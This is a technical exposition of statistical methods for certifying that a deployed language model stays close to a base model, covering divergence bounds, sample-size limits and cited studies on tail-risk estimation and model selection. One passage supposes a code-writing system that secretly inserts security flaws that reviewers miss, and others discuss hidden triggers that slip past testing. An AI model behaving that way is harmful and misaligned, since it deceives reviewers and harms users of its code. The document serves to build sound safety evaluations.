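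Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *A Randomized Approach to Tight Privacy Accounting*, start from the problem that δ is often easy to estimate and hard to bound. For a sequence of 1,200 algorithms that each add Gaussian noise, the estimates from two leading methods coincide with the exact δ. Their upper bounds are much worse. One becomes ineffective for δ below 10⁻¹⁰, and the other is too high over the whole range. Their procedure turns an estimate into a guarantee:

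1. Estimate δ by any method, giving δ_est.
2. Draw m samples from P and average max(1 − e^(ε − L), 0), which is the hockey-stick average. Accept the estimate if the result is below δ_est/τ − Δ, where τ is at most 1 and Δ is a safety margin.
3. If the check passes, run the algorithm. Otherwise release nothing.

Wang and colleagues relax both of the verifier's error rates because a slight underestimate of δ does little harm. The τ-relaxed false positive rate is the largest probability of accepting an algorithm whose true δ is above δ_est/τ. The ρ-relaxed false negative rate is the largest probability of rejecting one whose true δ is below δ_est/ρ. With τ = 0.9, the verifier only has to reject algorithms whose true δ is more than 11% above the estimate.

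Their main theorem is that the whole procedure is (ε, δ_est/τ)-private if the τ-relaxed false positive rate is at most δ_est/τ. In the proof, if the true δ is at most δ_est/τ, running the algorithm meets the guarantee. If it is larger, the algorithm runs only when the verifier errs, so the procedure breaks the e^ε limit with probability at most δ_est/τ. Only one case can hold for a given algorithm, so the two δ_est/τ bounds are not added together.

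A precise estimate takes many samples. The sample-size theorem requires m ≥ (2ν/Δ²)·ln(τ/δ_est), where ν bounds the average squared value of one sample. Wang and colleagues set Δ = 0.4·(1/τ − 1/ρ)·δ_est, with ρ halfway between τ and 1 in their experiments. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so its average square is at most its average, which is δ_est/τ at the border of what the verifier must reject. With ν = δ_est/τ and δ_est = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 4.6 billion samples at τ = 0.9 and 60 million at τ = 0.5.

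For smaller δ, nearly every sample is zero, so Wang and colleagues switch to importance sampling. They draw from a distorted distribution that produces large L more often and reweight the results. The privacy loss in private training is a sum over many steps, and an extreme total usually comes from a single extreme step, so they distort only one randomly chosen step. This requires a formula for the tail, which is available for Gaussian noise.

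With importance sampling, the guarantee was indistinguishable from the exact δ for τ above 0.9, even where the older upper bound had become meaningless. The check took under two minutes on one GPU at τ = 0.99. For an image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.6, replacing the upper bound with the verified estimate reduced test error by about 7% in relative terms.

A developer could use the same procedure to decide whether to deploy a model, falling back on the base model if the check fails. Let d be the largest E_γ the developer will accept and α the verifier's false positive rate. By the same two cases, the probability of harm in one run, averaged over the randomness of the check as well, is at most γQ(A) + max(d, α). With 100,000 samples, d and α can both be 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, the value at which ln(1/α)/n equals α. The analogy with private algorithms weakens after the first run, because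 a private algorithm typically releases its result once, while a chatbot answers many prompts after one check and a verification error would affect all of them.

Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, use the method for a form of private training in which the noise is correlated from step to step, so the standard ways of adding up privacy loss don't work. The number of ways one person's data could enter the training run grows exponentially with the run's length, but they compute the density ratio exactly with a recursion that works backwards from the last step. They then average under P.

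Their version always returns an algorithm, because the developer's list of candidates, ordered by increasing noise, ends with one that already has a proof. The verifier checks each of the others on fresh samples, and the developer runs the least noisy candidate such that it and all noisier candidates pass. If the verifier accepts any given bad candidate with probability at most q, the guarantee is δ + q(1 − δ) however many candidates there are, because a bad candidate can be chosen only if the noisiest bad one passes. Clipped versions of a language model, listed by decreasing β with the base model last, would also satisfy the ordering condition, because lowering β never raises E_γ for any γ.

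Dong and Ganesh applied this to a production training run with 14.7 million examples, at ε = 10 and δ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Each check used 7.5 billion samples and took 300 processor-days. They reduced the noise by 25% at the same privacy guarantee.

### Squared Hellinger distance

As the discussion of ratio caps noted, samples can also bound the squared Hellinger distance without a cap. That distance,

H = Σ (√p − √q)² = 2·(1 − E_P[√(q/p)]),

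needs only a lower bound on the average of √(q/p), which is never negative. Replacing every value above some b with b lowers that average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is still valid for the original. The clipped values lie between 0 and b, and the usual bounds apply. For the earlier Gaussian L with mean 0.2, where H is 0.098, the empirical Bernstein inequality with b = 5 and 100,000 samples gives H ≤ 0.105 at 99% confidence.

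As a limit on rare harm, H does poorly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 − H/2 ≤ √(P(A)·Q(A)) + √((1 − P(A))·(1 − Q(A))),

so when Q(A) is close to zero, P(A) can be as large as 1 − (1 − H/2)². For H = 0.105 this is 10%, whereas counting exceedances in the same sample gives 0.0046%.

The main use of H is the earlier inequality KL ≤ (2 + ln M)·H, a result that Grünwald and Mehta generalise. To prove it, write s = √(p/q), so that

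KL = Σ q·(s²·ln s² − s² + 1) and H = Σ q·(s − 1)².

It is enough to prove for every output that s²·ln s² − s² + 1 is at most (2 + ln M)·(s − 1)².

- If s ≥ 1, then ln M ≥ ln s², so it suffices to prove the inequality with ln s² in place of ln M. This rearranges to ln s ≤ f(s), where f(s) = (3s − 1)(s − 1)/(2(2s − 1)). Both sides are zero at s = 1, and the slope of f exceeds the slope of ln s by (s − 1)²(3s − 1)/(s(2s − 1)²), which is never negative.
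- If s < 1, the factor 2 alone is enough. Because ln(1/s) ≥ 2(1 − s)/(1 + s), the right side exceeds the left by at least (1 − s)³/(1 + s).

With H ≤ 0.105, a cap of ln M = 10 gives KL ≤ 1.3 nats, while a cap of ln M = 1,000 gives a bound of about 100 nats.

### The 1/n floor and direct testing

An evaluator could object that this does no better than running the model and counting harms. If 100,000 runs contain no recognized harm, the same binomial argument gives an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the harm rate, without needing a base model or any densities.

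No method can push the additive term much below 1/n. Suppose the deployed system is identical to the base. The earlier adversary can move probability w from scattered ordinary outputs to a set that the base almost never produces, leaving every other density unchanged. This raises E_γ from zero to almost w. By the earlier calculation for 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, a valid bound must allow for w = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ in half of all evaluations, so the limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ is close to the best possible.

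To certify a harm rate near 10⁻⁹, either method needs about 4.6 billion clean samples. The 7.5 billion samples in Dong and Ganesh's production case are about 98 times 1/δ. That many language model outputs, at 1,000 tokens each, would be 7.5 trillion tokens. Importance sampling avoids the minimum sample count for Gaussian noise because a formula gives the locations of the large ratios. For a language model, the evaluator would have to know which outputs have large ratios, and those outputs are missing from the samples.

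Direct testing is also better when the deployed system differs from its base for good reasons, because every skill the base lacks adds to the hockey-stick divergence E_γ, whether or not it is dangerous. The tuned GPT-2 would pass a direct test at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ if it produced no recognized harm, but its limit from E_γ is about 1%.

The density ratio is more useful than direct testing when nobody can recognize the harm, because direct testing needs a judge, human or automated, to identify each harmful output. The inequality P(A) ≤ γQ(A) + E_γ holds for every event A, so a single set of samples and one confidence statement also cover harms that nobody has thought to define. Direct testing can still handle many harms if each has its own judge. Testing 1,000 listed harms raises the direct limit only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of harms.

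Suppose the deployed system writes code and in one run in 1,000 inserts a security flaw too subtle for any reviewer to notice. The base does this once in a billion runs. Among 100,000 samples from the deployed system, about 100 contain the flaw, but the reviewers find none. Direct testing then certifies a harm rate of at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than a twentieth of the true rate. With γ = e⁵, E_γ must be at least 0.001 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the evaluator should see about 100 or more samples with L above 5. The evaluator will therefore refuse the certificate without knowing what the flaw is.

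The protection depends on Q(A) being small, and samples cannot establish that if nobody can recognize the harm. The figure of one in a billion has to rest on some other reason to trust the base model, such as how its developers built it or who produced the behaviour it copies. If the base model inserts the same flaw in one run in 1,000, the deployed system can do so too, even if every L is close to zero.

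## When the densities cannot be computed

Counting large ratios requires no assumptions about tails, but it still requires both densities at every sampled output. For a pipeline of drafts, tool calls and filters, the evaluator can compute ln q(x) for each output but not ln p(x), and so cannot compute L.

### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Since L = ln p(x) − ln q(x), the divergence splits into two averages:

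KL(P||Q) = E_P[−ln q(x)] − H(P), where H(P) = E_P[−ln p(x)].

The first is the cross-entropy, which is large when P often produces outputs to which the base assigns low probability. The second is the entropy of P, which measures how varied its outputs are. A system with m possible outputs has entropy at most ln m, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

The cross-entropy can be estimated accurately from samples. The earlier floor on token probabilities keeps −ln q(x) between 0 and 20,000 for outputs of 1,000 tokens, so McAllester and Stratos's interval for its average applies. The variance-sensitive inequalities give tighter bounds. If −ln q(x) has a standard deviation of 50 nats, the empirical Bernstein margin with a million samples is 0.41 nats at 99% confidence.

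To turn this into an upper bound on KL, the evaluator must subtract a lower bound on the entropy H(P).

### The entropy limit

McAllester and Stratos prove that samples cannot support a large one. Let B be a rule that turns N ≥ 50 samples into a lower bound on entropy, valid for every discrete distribution with failure probability δ. Suppose B uses only the sample's type, which records how many outputs occurred once, how many occurred twice, and so on. Then for every P and every k ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k,

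B ≤ ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + ln(2k).

The proof compares P with a decoy distribution that keeps the kN² most likely outputs of P at their original probabilities and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN². The decoy has 2kN² outputs, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), and B exceeds ln(2kN²) on samples from the decoy with probability at most δ. If P has fewer than 2kN² outputs, its own entropy is below this limit and no decoy is needed. Outside the top kN², every output has probability at most 1/(kN²) under both distributions. N samples contain about N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of these rarer outputs repeats is at most about 1/(2k). Without such a repeat, samples from P and from the decoy have types with the same distribution, so B also has the same distribution under both. Allowing for a repeat under either distribution gives the 1.01/k term.

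Now suppose the base is uniform over 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs and the deployed system is identical to it. The cross-entropy is exactly 100·ln 2 = 69.3 nats, so the evaluator needs no samples to estimate it. The table sets k = 100 and δ = 0.01, so each row holds in about 98% of evaluations.

| Samples N | Highest entropy bound | Lowest certified KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 23.7 nats | 45.6 nats |
| 10⁶ | 32.9 nats | 36.4 nats |
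| 10⁹ | 46.7 nats | 22.6 nats |
| 10¹² | 60.6 nats | 8.8 nats |

The true KL is zero in every row. A certificate of 36.4 nats does not rule out a system that does harm on every run, if the base produces that harm more often than about once in 6 × 10¹⁵ runs.

A lower bound on entropy limits how well any predictor can predict the outputs. McAllester and Stratos remark that such a bound on text would amount to a proof that superintelligent models do not exist, and they find it unsurprising that samples are not enough to establish one.

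### Looking at the outputs themselves

Besides noticing repeated outputs, an evaluator can read each output and compare it with everything they know about Q. The theorem does not cover rules that do this, but in this example the extra information does not help.

Imagine a system that draws a random 40-bit number and returns the matching entry from a fixed table of 2⁴⁰ outputs, about a trillion. Its entropy is at most 40·ln 2 whatever the table contains, so its KL from the uniform base is at least 60·ln 2 = 41.6 nats. A valid upper bound U therefore falls below 41.6 with probability at most α. This holds for every table, so it also holds on average over tables whose entries are random draws from Q. In a million runs, the system picks a million different entries with probability 0.63. Its outputs are then a million independent draws from Q, which is exactly what a system identical to the base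 would have produced. Hence

0.63 · Pr_Q[U < 41.6] ≤ α.

When a system is identical to the base, a valid upper bound on the divergence at α = 0.01 is at least 41.6 nats in more than 98% of evaluations.

The same system also makes upper bounds on the hockey-stick divergence E_γ uninformative. The outputs in its table together have probability 1 under the system and at most 2⁻⁶⁰ under the base, so E_γ is almost exactly 1 for any moderate γ, and a valid upper bound must usually be close to 1 too. The problem is worse for text. If the base's outputs have an entropy of 1,000 nats, a table of texts drawn from the base has a KL of about 970 nats, and nearly every certificate must be about that large too.

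Such systems are plausible in practice. If a server starts its random number generator from a 64-bit seed for each reply, its distribution over replies has an entropy of at most about 44 nats, however long the reply. Evaluators who work with densities avoid the problem by assuming that the generator is truly random, which the samples do not show. Without densities or an assumption of that kind, an evaluator can still test directly for recognisable harms.

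### Variational estimators err on the wrong side

One natural idea is to train a model r to imitate the pipeline and use it in place of p. Adding and subtracting ln p(x) shows what the evaluator then measures:

E_P[ln(r(x)/q(x))] = KL(P||Q) − KL(P||r).

The answer is too low by the imitation error KL(P||r). Bounding that error from above requires solving the original problem again, with r as the base distribution.

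The Donsker–Varadhan bound, which underlies many neural estimators of KL, has the same defect. For any bounded function f,

KL(P||Q) ≥ E_P[f(x)] − ln E_Q[e^(f(x))].

The proof substitutes r(x) = q(x)·e^(f(x))/E_Q[e^(f(x))], which is a probability distribution, into the identity above. Equality holds when f is the log density ratio. An evaluator with samples from both systems can train a neural network f to maximize the right side, and better training moves the result up towards the true KL. The evaluator can't tell from the training how far the result still is from the true KL, because the network never learns to give a high value to an improbable string that its data don't contain.

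The sample version isn't even a dependable lower bound. It estimates E_Q[e^f] with a sample average, but outputs too rare to appear in the sample can dominate that expectation. The estimate can therefore exceed the true KL, but only by chance. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake of this kind in the theory behind mutual information neural estimation (MINE), a popular method. The proof that MINE needs only a modest number of samples applied Hoeffding's inequality as if e^f had the same range as f. The correct number grows exponentially with the range of f.

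They also compared estimators of the mutual information between pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. Mutual information is the KL between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Each method trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs, with settings chosen to bring its estimate as close as possible to the known answer.

| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | Contrastive estimator | Difference of entropies |
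|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimator, which picks the true partner of a variable out of a batch, cannot exceed ln 128 = 4.85. The estimator in the last column fits a separate model for each of two entropies and subtracts one entropy from the other. Both entropies tend to be overestimated, so their difference can be too high or too low. This estimator did well here because simple models fit Gaussian data. McAllester and Stratos offer it as an estimate without a guarantee.

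### Samples from both systems

Sometimes the evaluator cannot compute q(x) either, for instance when the base is a record of human behaviour. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that the worst-case mean squared error of every estimator is then infinite at every sample size, even if there are only two possible outputs. Suppose P is a fair coin and the base gives heads a probability of either e^(−s) or 1/(2s). With s = 1,000,000, the KL is about 500,000 nats in the first case and 6.6 in the second, but 10,000 samples from either base contain no heads at least 99.5% of the time. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, and explain that the distribution of the data changes smoothly as a base probability approaches zero, but KL does not.

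A known cap M on p(x)/q(x) makes the error finite. Both papers find the best achievable worst-case mean squared error, up to constant factors, for n_P samples from P, n_Q samples from Q and k possible outputs:

(k/(n_P·ln k) + k·M/(n_Q·ln k))² + (ln M)²/n_P + M/n_Q.

The squared term comes from bias, because outputs that appear rarely or never distort the estimate in a consistent direction. This term vanishes only if n_P is much larger than k/ln k and n_Q is much larger than k·M/ln k. Counting frequencies, with a small correction for zero counts, requires only ln k times as many samples. Han and colleagues' estimator does not require knowing k or M, though its error depends on both.

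The theorems require M to be at least of order (ln k)², so the table uses M = 10,000. The entries are thresholds, up to constants, below which every estimator has a substantial worst-case error.

| Output space | Samples from P | Samples from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million outputs | 72,000 | 720 million |
| Texts of 3 tokens, vocabulary 50,000 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ outputs | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10³² |

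The method is therefore practical for a multiple-choice answer or a short label, but not for a paragraph. If Q is known exactly, the last column no longer applies, but the first still does. The Hellinger distance again needs no cap, but Han and colleagues show that estimating it still takes more than about k/ln k samples from each system.

Estimating KL is no easier for continuous outputs. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, note that a density on the unit interval can be a histogram with any number of bars, so estimating its KL from the uniform distribution includes every discrete entropy problem. They study an estimator that compares the distances from each point sampled from P to its nearest neighbours in the P sample and in the Q sample. For densities that are smooth, confined to a bounded region and bounded away from zero,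 its bias with n samples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, and no method can do much better. In 100 dimensions, halving the bias takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many samples.

### Intervals for an expected log ratio

If the pipeline contains a known model g, the evaluator can at least average ln(g(x)/q(x)) over the pipeline's outputs. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case, the average of ln(p₀/p₁) over outputs from a third distribution p*, which equals KL(p*||p₁) − KL(p*||p₀). When p₀ = p*, this average is KL(p*||p₁).

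First they let the evaluator know p₀ and p₁ exactly and draw N samples from p*. Any distribution-free interval with failure probability δ then has, with probability at least 1 − 8δ, a width of at least

(KL(p₀||p₁) + KL(p₁||p₀))/N.

Replacing a share 1/N of p* with p₀ raises the average, replacing it with p₁ lowers it, and the two results differ by exactly this amount. For either replacement, the probability that N samples contain no draw from it is at least 1/4. For two models 1,000 nats apart in each direction and 100,000 samples, the interval must be at least 0.02 nats wide. Amalanshu and colleagues describe this limit as weak. An adversary who adds the most extreme output, as in the earlier impossibility proof, forces a wider interval.

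A second theorem gives a much larger minimum width,

KL(p*||p₀) + KL(p*||p₁) − 2 ln N.

They state the formula for the same evaluator, but it cannot hold in that case. If ln(p₀/p₁) always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, an evaluator who knows both densities can report that range and always be right, even when p* is hundreds of nats from both. The formula does hold for an evaluator who knows p* and has N samples from each of p₀ and p₁, by the mixture argument behind the ln N limit on KL lower bounds. If both divergences are 30 nats and N is a million, the interval is at least 32 nats wide. Amalanshu and colleagues respond by adding samples from p* when training ratio estimators, which reduced the error on most of their benchmarks but comes with no guarantee.

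Other divergences escape the limit on lower bounds. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the decoy proof to measures of shared information built from any f-divergence, a family that includes KL and total variation. For rules that use only the sample's type, the highest certifiable value with m = 2kN² is

f(m)/m + (1 − 1/m)·f(0).

For KL, f(t) = t·ln t and the ceiling is ln(2kN²). For total variation, f(t) = |t − 1|/2 and the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²), just below the maximum of 1. With N = 100 and k = 100, the ceilings are 14.5 nats and 0.9999995. Samples can still help an evaluator show that two systems differ. If a classifier flags 90% of the pipeline's outputs and 10% of the base's, their total variation is about 0.8 or more. But a classifier that finds no difference does not show that the systems are close, since it would also find no difference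 for the system with a table of a trillion outputs.

### Using the pipeline's structure

The limits so far apply when the pipeline is a black box. An evaluator who knows how the pipeline works can often bound p(x) from above, which is enough because replacing p(x) with an upper bound can only raise L.

A pipeline that returns one of N drafts from a model with density g, as best-of-N sampling does, has p(x) ≤ N·g(x). A pipeline that redraws until a filter accepts has p(x) ≤ g(x)/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate, which the evaluator can bound from below by counting accepted drafts. If the evaluator uses these bounds in place of p, eight drafts add ln 8 = 2.1 nats to every log ratio, and a filter that accepts 90% of drafts adds 0.1. The methods for caps, moments and exceedances then apply to the adjusted log ratios.

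More complicated systems call for another route. Let z stand for everything the system does on the way to the output x, and compare the joint distributions of z and x. The log ratio of the joint densities is ln(p(x)/q(x)) + ln(p(z|x)/q(z|x)), and averaging under P gives

KL(P(z,x)||Q(z,x)) = KL(P(x)||Q(x)) + E_P[KL(P(z|x)||Q(z|x))].

The last term is never negative, so the joint KL is an upper bound on the KL between outputs. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025), a paper on games played over large networks, uses this chain rule to prove a form of the data processing inequality. In its proof, when both systems pass through the same random mechanism, that mechanism's probabilities cancel from the ratio. So if the deployed agent and the base call the same search engine, computing the ratio requires only the probabilities of the tokens each model wrote, not the probability of the search results.

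Reasoning models are the standard example. They write a hidden trace z before the answer x, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the joint probability over all traces. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which replaces the written trace with a short code of special tokens, calls the corresponding sum intractable. The joint probability of one trace and one answer is a product over tokens, so the evaluator can compute the joint log ratio for every sampled run. A harmful answer is also an event defined on the pair (z, x), so the harm limit from counting exceedances holds unchanged with the joint log ratio in place of L.

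### How loose the joint bound can be

The excess is the average divergence between the two systems' traces given the same answer. Suppose a base model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the deployed model 80%. The KL between their answers is 0.09 nats. If the deployed model also phrases its reasoning differently, with a divergence of 0.05 nats per token over 2,000 tokens, the joint KL is at least 100 nats. Nearly every run would exceed a threshold of 20, so the harm limit would be useless.

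The excess of the joint KL over the output KL can also be zero. Suppose a system reruns the base until a checker accepts the answer. Given an accepted answer, the system's traces have the same distribution as the base's. If the checker accepts with probability 1%, the joint KL and the output KL both equal ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

Training does not aim for that solution by default. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. It measures drift as the KL from a fixed distribution of human language to the model's joint distribution of trace and answer, and proves that this drift can grow without limit while expected reward never falls. Under supervised fine-tuning on written examples, the drift has a finite limit. This KL has the human-language distribution as its first argument, whereas a certificate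 needs the deployed model first. In that direction, a floor on the base model's probabilities keeps the KL finite, but a 1,000-token trace could still contribute thousands of nats.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training when the base could not already do the task, so the joint bound is likely to be loosest for newly learned skills. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward. That theorem depends partly on the direction of their KL. Wrong answers have some probability in human language, so their KL is infinite for a model that never makes a mistake. In the other direction, perfect accuracy requires a KL of only ln(1/Q(correct answer)), as in the system with the checker.

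The probability of an image from a diffusion model is also hard to compute, because the model turns noise into the image over many small random steps. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that developers usually penalise the squared difference between the tuned and original models' steps. With suitable weights, this penalty equals the KL between whole sampling paths, which is an upper bound on the KL between images. The penalty also applies when the tuned model takes a different path to the same images. Adding a penalty on the images themselves produced up to 29% more diversity at the same reward. These added penalties, such as the distance between average image features, are not upper bounds on KL.

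### Guessing the hidden steps

The joint bound is one member of a family. Saad, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022), in *Estimators of Entropy and Information via Inference in Probabilistic Models*, bound the entropy of an output from both sides when only the joint density is computable. They train a model r(z|x) to guess which hidden steps led to x. Combining their two bounds gives

KL(P||Q) ≤ E[ln(p(z,x)/r(z|x))] − E[ln(q(z′,x)/s(z′|x))],

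where z and x come from a run of the deployed system and z′ comes from a second guessing model s. The excess is the average of KL(P(z|x)||r(z|x)) plus the average of KL(s(z|x)||Q(z|x)). Setting both guessers to Q(z|x) gives back the joint bound, and better guessers make it tighter. The entropy limit doesn't apply, because the evaluator now uses the system's internal probabilities and not only its outputs.

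The simplest choice for s is to draw traces from the base without looking at the answer x. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the estimate of ln q(x) is then too low by the divergence between the base's ordinary traces and its traces given x. This divergence is zero if every trace makes the answer equally likely.

Using several guesses per output tightens the bound, but slowly. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) averages the ratio p(z,x)/r(z|x) over the true trace and K guessed ones before taking the logarithm, and proves that the bound never loosens as K grows and converges to the truth. Since the average is at least 1/(K + 1) times the true trace's ratio, K guesses can lower the bound on ln p(x) by at most ln(K + 1). A million guesses lower it by at most 13.8 nats, so a bound that started 100 nats too high would still be at least 86 nats too high.

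In *AIDE*, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017) use the same construction to estimate the sum of the KLs in both directions between two sampling algorithms. Their estimate is an upper bound on average. As sampling became accurate for one family of algorithms, the estimate fell to zero, as expected. For Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches its output through a long random walk, the guesses about the walk were so poor that Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka judged the method not yet practical.

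An estimator whose average is an upper bound on KL does not by itself give a high-confidence upper bound. Saad and colleagues prove that the logarithm of an importance ratio rarely lies far above its target, using the same Markov argument that gave L a light lower tail. The upper bound on KL reverses the signs of both logarithms, so the sampled quantity again has a light lower tail and an uncontrolled upper tail. The evaluator still needs a cap or a moment limit on p(z,x)/r(z|x) and s(z|x)/q(z,x), or can only estimate how often the joint log ratio exceeds a threshold.

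## Prompts, model selection and repeated checks

Every bound so far assumes independent samples from the system as people will use it. In practice, evaluators test with prompts that differ from those users send, pick the best of several models, or keep sampling until the result looks good. The last two problems have simple remedies, but the mismatch in prompts does not.

### A rare prompt inside an average

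Each run of a chatbot starts with a prompt s, which both systems answer. The prompt's own probability is the same under both, so it cancels from L. The KL is then an average over prompts,

KL(P||Q) = E_s[KL_s],

where KL_s is the divergence between the two systems' answers to s.

Suppose the systems differ on only one prompt, which is drawn with probability 1 in 100,000, and KL_s there is 1,000 nats. The average is then 0.01 nats. An evaluator who draws 100,000 prompts and one answer to each has a 37% chance of missing that prompt, and even the exact average would not reveal it. If the base does harm on that prompt with probability 10⁻⁹, a KL_s of 20.7 nats is enough for the deployed system to do harm on it every time. That adds 0.0002 nats to the average. The exceedance limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ allows up to four such prompts.

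The harm rate then depends on who writes the prompts. If users discover the bad prompt and share it until it makes up one request in 100, the harm rate becomes 1% although the model has not changed. If no prompt is more than K times as common in use as in testing, the average harm rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing. For K = 1,000, an upper limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ becomes 4.6%, and no one can guarantee a value of K when attackers choose the prompts. A filter that caps the density ratio on every prompt avoids this problem.

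### What a bound per prompt costs

A bound on the average exceedance rate across prompts also limits the rate for most individual prompts. By Markov's inequality, if L exceeds c in at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of runs, then at most 0.46% of prompts can have an exceedance rate above 1%. To cover every prompt on a list of 100,000, the evaluator needs to test each one separately and divide the 1% failure probability among the 100,000 tests.

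| Limit certified for each prompt | Clean samples per prompt | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 160 million |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 350,000 | 35 billion |

Safety evaluations usually draw only one or a few outputs per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method needs fewer samples because it draws from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights the results. The reweighted average is never negative, and its expected value is at most the true harm rate. By Markov's inequality, the average exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so one twentieth of the average is a lower bound on the true rate with at least 95% confidence. The method gives no upper bound, because the unsafe model may rarely produce the particular harm that the target model does.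 *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also obtains a rigorous lower bound for one prompt, by steering generation towards harmful outputs, but this cannot prove that the prompt is safe either.

Prompts outside the list are harder still. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) considers an evaluator who sees one outcome for each of n random inputs and wants an interval for the average outcome on a new input. If there are many more than n² plausible inputs, no distribution-free interval can shrink to zero width, even when the evaluator knows how often each input occurs. Nearly every input then appears at most once, so a single bad outcome could come from an input that always fails or one that seldom does. For n = 100,000, n² is 10 billion, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion three-token prompts. The minimum width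 scales with the variance of a single outcome, so the theorem is weak for very rare harms, where the Markov argument already covers most prompts.

Developers can also extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test prompt elicits a bad output and transform it to ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given ψ eventually falls along a straight line, fit that line to the ten highest values, and use it to predict the highest p in the larger set. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They can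 help developers decide where to look, but the fitted line may not hold for a hidden trigger that no test prompt resembles.

### A million uses

Log ratios add over independent uses, so the KL of m uses is m times the KL of one. The earlier certificate of 0.26 nats becomes 260,000 nats after a million uses. Keeping the total at 1 nat requires certifying 10⁻⁶ nats per use, which takes about 4 billion samples with a ratio cap of ln M = 1,000. Even a total of 1 nat is a weak guarantee. If the base has a harm rate of 10⁻⁹ per use, it has a 0.1% chance of doing any harm in a million uses, but a total KL of 1 nat allows the deployed system a 22% chance.

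Additive harm terms also accumulate across uses. If use i causes harm with probability pᵢ, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. The table applies this formula to limits from earlier sections, for the same base.

| Guarantee for one use | Limit per use | Over 1,000 uses | Over 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap, ln M ≤ 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003% | 0.27% |
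| D₄ ≤ 1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04% | 32% |
| No L above 5 in 100,000 samples | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9% | 100% |
| Certified KL of 0.26 nats | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the certificate allows up to 50 harmful runs in a million, so it no longer rules out the harm rates a developer would worry about. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. Keeping the chance of any harm over m uses to about 1% requires a limit of 0.01/m per use. Certifying that limit at 99% confidence takes about 460·m clean samples, or 460 times as many test runs as uses.

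### Choosing among candidates

Suppose a developer has 50 models, each with an exceedance rate just above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Each model has about a 1% chance of getting through 100,000 samples without an exceedance, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses this figure to illustrate the problem. If the developer releases whichever model had the cleanest test, the nominal 1% error rate becomes about 40%. Retesting one model on 50 fresh batches and reporting the clean one has the same effect. Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control to address this bias, which makes risk estimates too low.

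The developer can correct for this by testing each of k candidates at failure probability α/k. The chance that any of the k bounds is false is then at most k × α/k = α, so the developer may choose among the candidates in any way. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses this rule to calibrate predictive models. The limit grows only logarithmically with k, as it did with the length of a list of harms. For 50 candidates it rises from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to ln(5,000)/100,000 = 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, and for a million candidates to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

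One model with many certificates needs the same correction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a model that may decline to answer and must keep its error rate below a target in each of 57 subjects. Dropping the correction raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14.0%, though the model answered fewer than 2% of the questions in that test. On a benchmark with five groups, the correction cut the share of questions answered from 58% to 48%.

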